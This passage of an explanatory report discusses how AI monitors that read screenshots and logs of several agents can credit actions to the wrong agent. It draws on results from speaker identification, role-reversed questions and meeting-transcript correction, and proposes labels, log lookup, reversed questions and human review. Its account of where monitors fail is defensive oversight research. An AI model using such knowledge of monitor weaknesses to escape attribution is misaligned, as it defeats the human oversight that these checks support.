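| Exam dialogues | 65.6 | 78.5 | 88.2 | 50.0 |
| Finding the spy | 29.2 | 40.5 | 48.2 | 23.8 |

More than half of the improvement on each task came from training without swapped voices. The same was true of the paired questions, where the original model got both clips right in 6 to 16 per cent of pairs, depending on the type of question. Training without swapped voices raised the overall figure to 43 per cent, and adding them raised it to 60 per cent. Much of the benefit therefore came from practice at identifying speakers, and perhaps from writing the transcript first. Rewarding only the final answer worked less well. Lee and colleagues noticed that the model then tracked people by vague descriptions such as "high pitch", which it could confuse later.

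Five people recorded 100 of the conversations from the three tasks to test whether the gains depended on synthetic speech. The trained model again did much better than the original, scoring 98 per cent against 50 on preferences, 83 against 63 on the exam dialogues and 70 against 40 on finding the spy. The last comparison is weak because it covers only 20 conversations.

Writing a transcript before every answer makes the model slower, which Lee and colleagues consider a problem for real-time use. The trained model also lost up to 4 percentage points on some tests of ordinary spoken dialogue. Asking untrained models to use labels such as "Speaker 1" did not help, so the labels are useful only if the model can assign them correctly.

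The same idea could work for monitors that read screenshots. A script could replay a session with the two agents' actions swapped and everything else unchanged, to produce training pairs that differ only in their binding. The speech results make this worth trying but do not show that it would work on images.

### Labels, logs and reversed questions

A developer can also change the record the model reads or the questions it answers, without changing the model itself. The experiments above do not test these measures on records of several AI agents, but results from other tasks give some idea of what to expect.

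With a stable name on every entry and screenshot, the monitor would not have to work out who is who. Speaker labels helped Gemini-3.1-Pro greatly with transcripts, but names may help less on screenshots, because the monitor still has to read each name and match it to the right window. The names must also stay the same across sessions, as speaker labels must across meetings.

Looking up the agent in a log goes further, because the monitor then only has to identify the event. But the monitor can still choose the wrong entry, for example when agent A deletes Invoices and agent B deletes Invoices-old a few seconds later. The program will then return the wrong name, and a reviewer may trust it more because it came from a log. A test of this design should measure how often the monitor chooses the wrong entry when several are similar.

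Reversing the roles in a question can expose some errors. The monitor answers both "Did A delete the folder?" and "Did B delete the folder?", and a program rejects the result if the two answers are the same. This guards against a bias towards "yes", but it can leave many cases to review. When Japanese sentences in the test by Abtahi and Maksud named the person acted upon first, InternVL3.5-8B accepted over 90 per cent of them, whether true or false. If its answers to the two versions were independent, it would answer yes to both about 90 per cent of the time, and nearly every case would need review.

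It would be better to ask the model who acted and have a program compare its answer with the claim than to ask the model to judge the claim itself. On the same sentences, the first method was almost always right, while the model's own judgments were little better than guesses.

Asking about both people is less useful if the model has truly swapped them, because its two answers will agree with each other. On questions about film clips, Qwen3.5-27B chose the other person's action about 5.7 per cent of the time, after correction for guessing. If all of these errors were true swaps, asking about both people would catch none of them. The same error rate would also arise if the model could not tell who did what on about 11.4 per cent of questions and picked at random each time. The two answers would then conflict in half of those cases, both be right by luck in a quarter, and both be wrong in a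 quarter. Undetected errors would fall from 5.7 to about 2.9 per cent, and another 5.7 per cent of cases would go to a human reviewer.

### Leaving doubtful cases to people

Conflicting answers are a sign that a case is doubtful, as is an answer such as "the record does not show which agent acted", if the monitor's instructions allow it. A monitor that has confidently swapped two agents will give neither sign, so people should also check some of its confident reports, especially before anyone acts on an accusation.

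*Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* tested human corrections to speaker labels in meeting transcripts. Its system shows participants a short summary every ten segments of speech. Anyone who notices a mistake can say, for example, that Rosa, not Sara, mentioned a risk. A language model then finds the passage and changes the label. The system can also keep that passage as a new sample of Rosa's voice.

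The experiment used 16 recorded meetings. A language model that had the correct transcript simulated the participants. The table shows the percentage of speech that the system credited to the wrong speaker, excluding overlapping speech.

| Version | Speaker error |
|---|---|
| Original system | 22.1 |
| Splits segments automatically when several people speak | 17.3 |
| Splits segments and applies corrections | 17.7 |
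| Splits segments, applies corrections and saves voice samples | 10.4 |

Relabelling the passages did not help beyond the automatic splitting. Each correction fixes at most one passage, and the system sometimes relabelled the wrong one. The large gain came from using the corrections to recognise the same person later. Similarly, if a human reviewer establishes that a session number belongs to agent A, a monitor could attribute every entry with that number to agent A.

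Corrections also take time. With the full system, the simulated participants made one about every 105 seconds. In a small trial by three of the researchers, 13 spoken corrections took up about 8 per cent of the time, and the software failed to detect 4 of them.

The simulated participants also knew who had said what, an advantage that a reviewer of AI agents would lack. Even so, only 79 per cent of their corrections were accurate in a manual check on other meetings. Someone reviewing a monitor's alert probably did not see the folder disappear. Without a log that names the agent, they would have to work out which agent was responsible from the same screenshots as the monitor.
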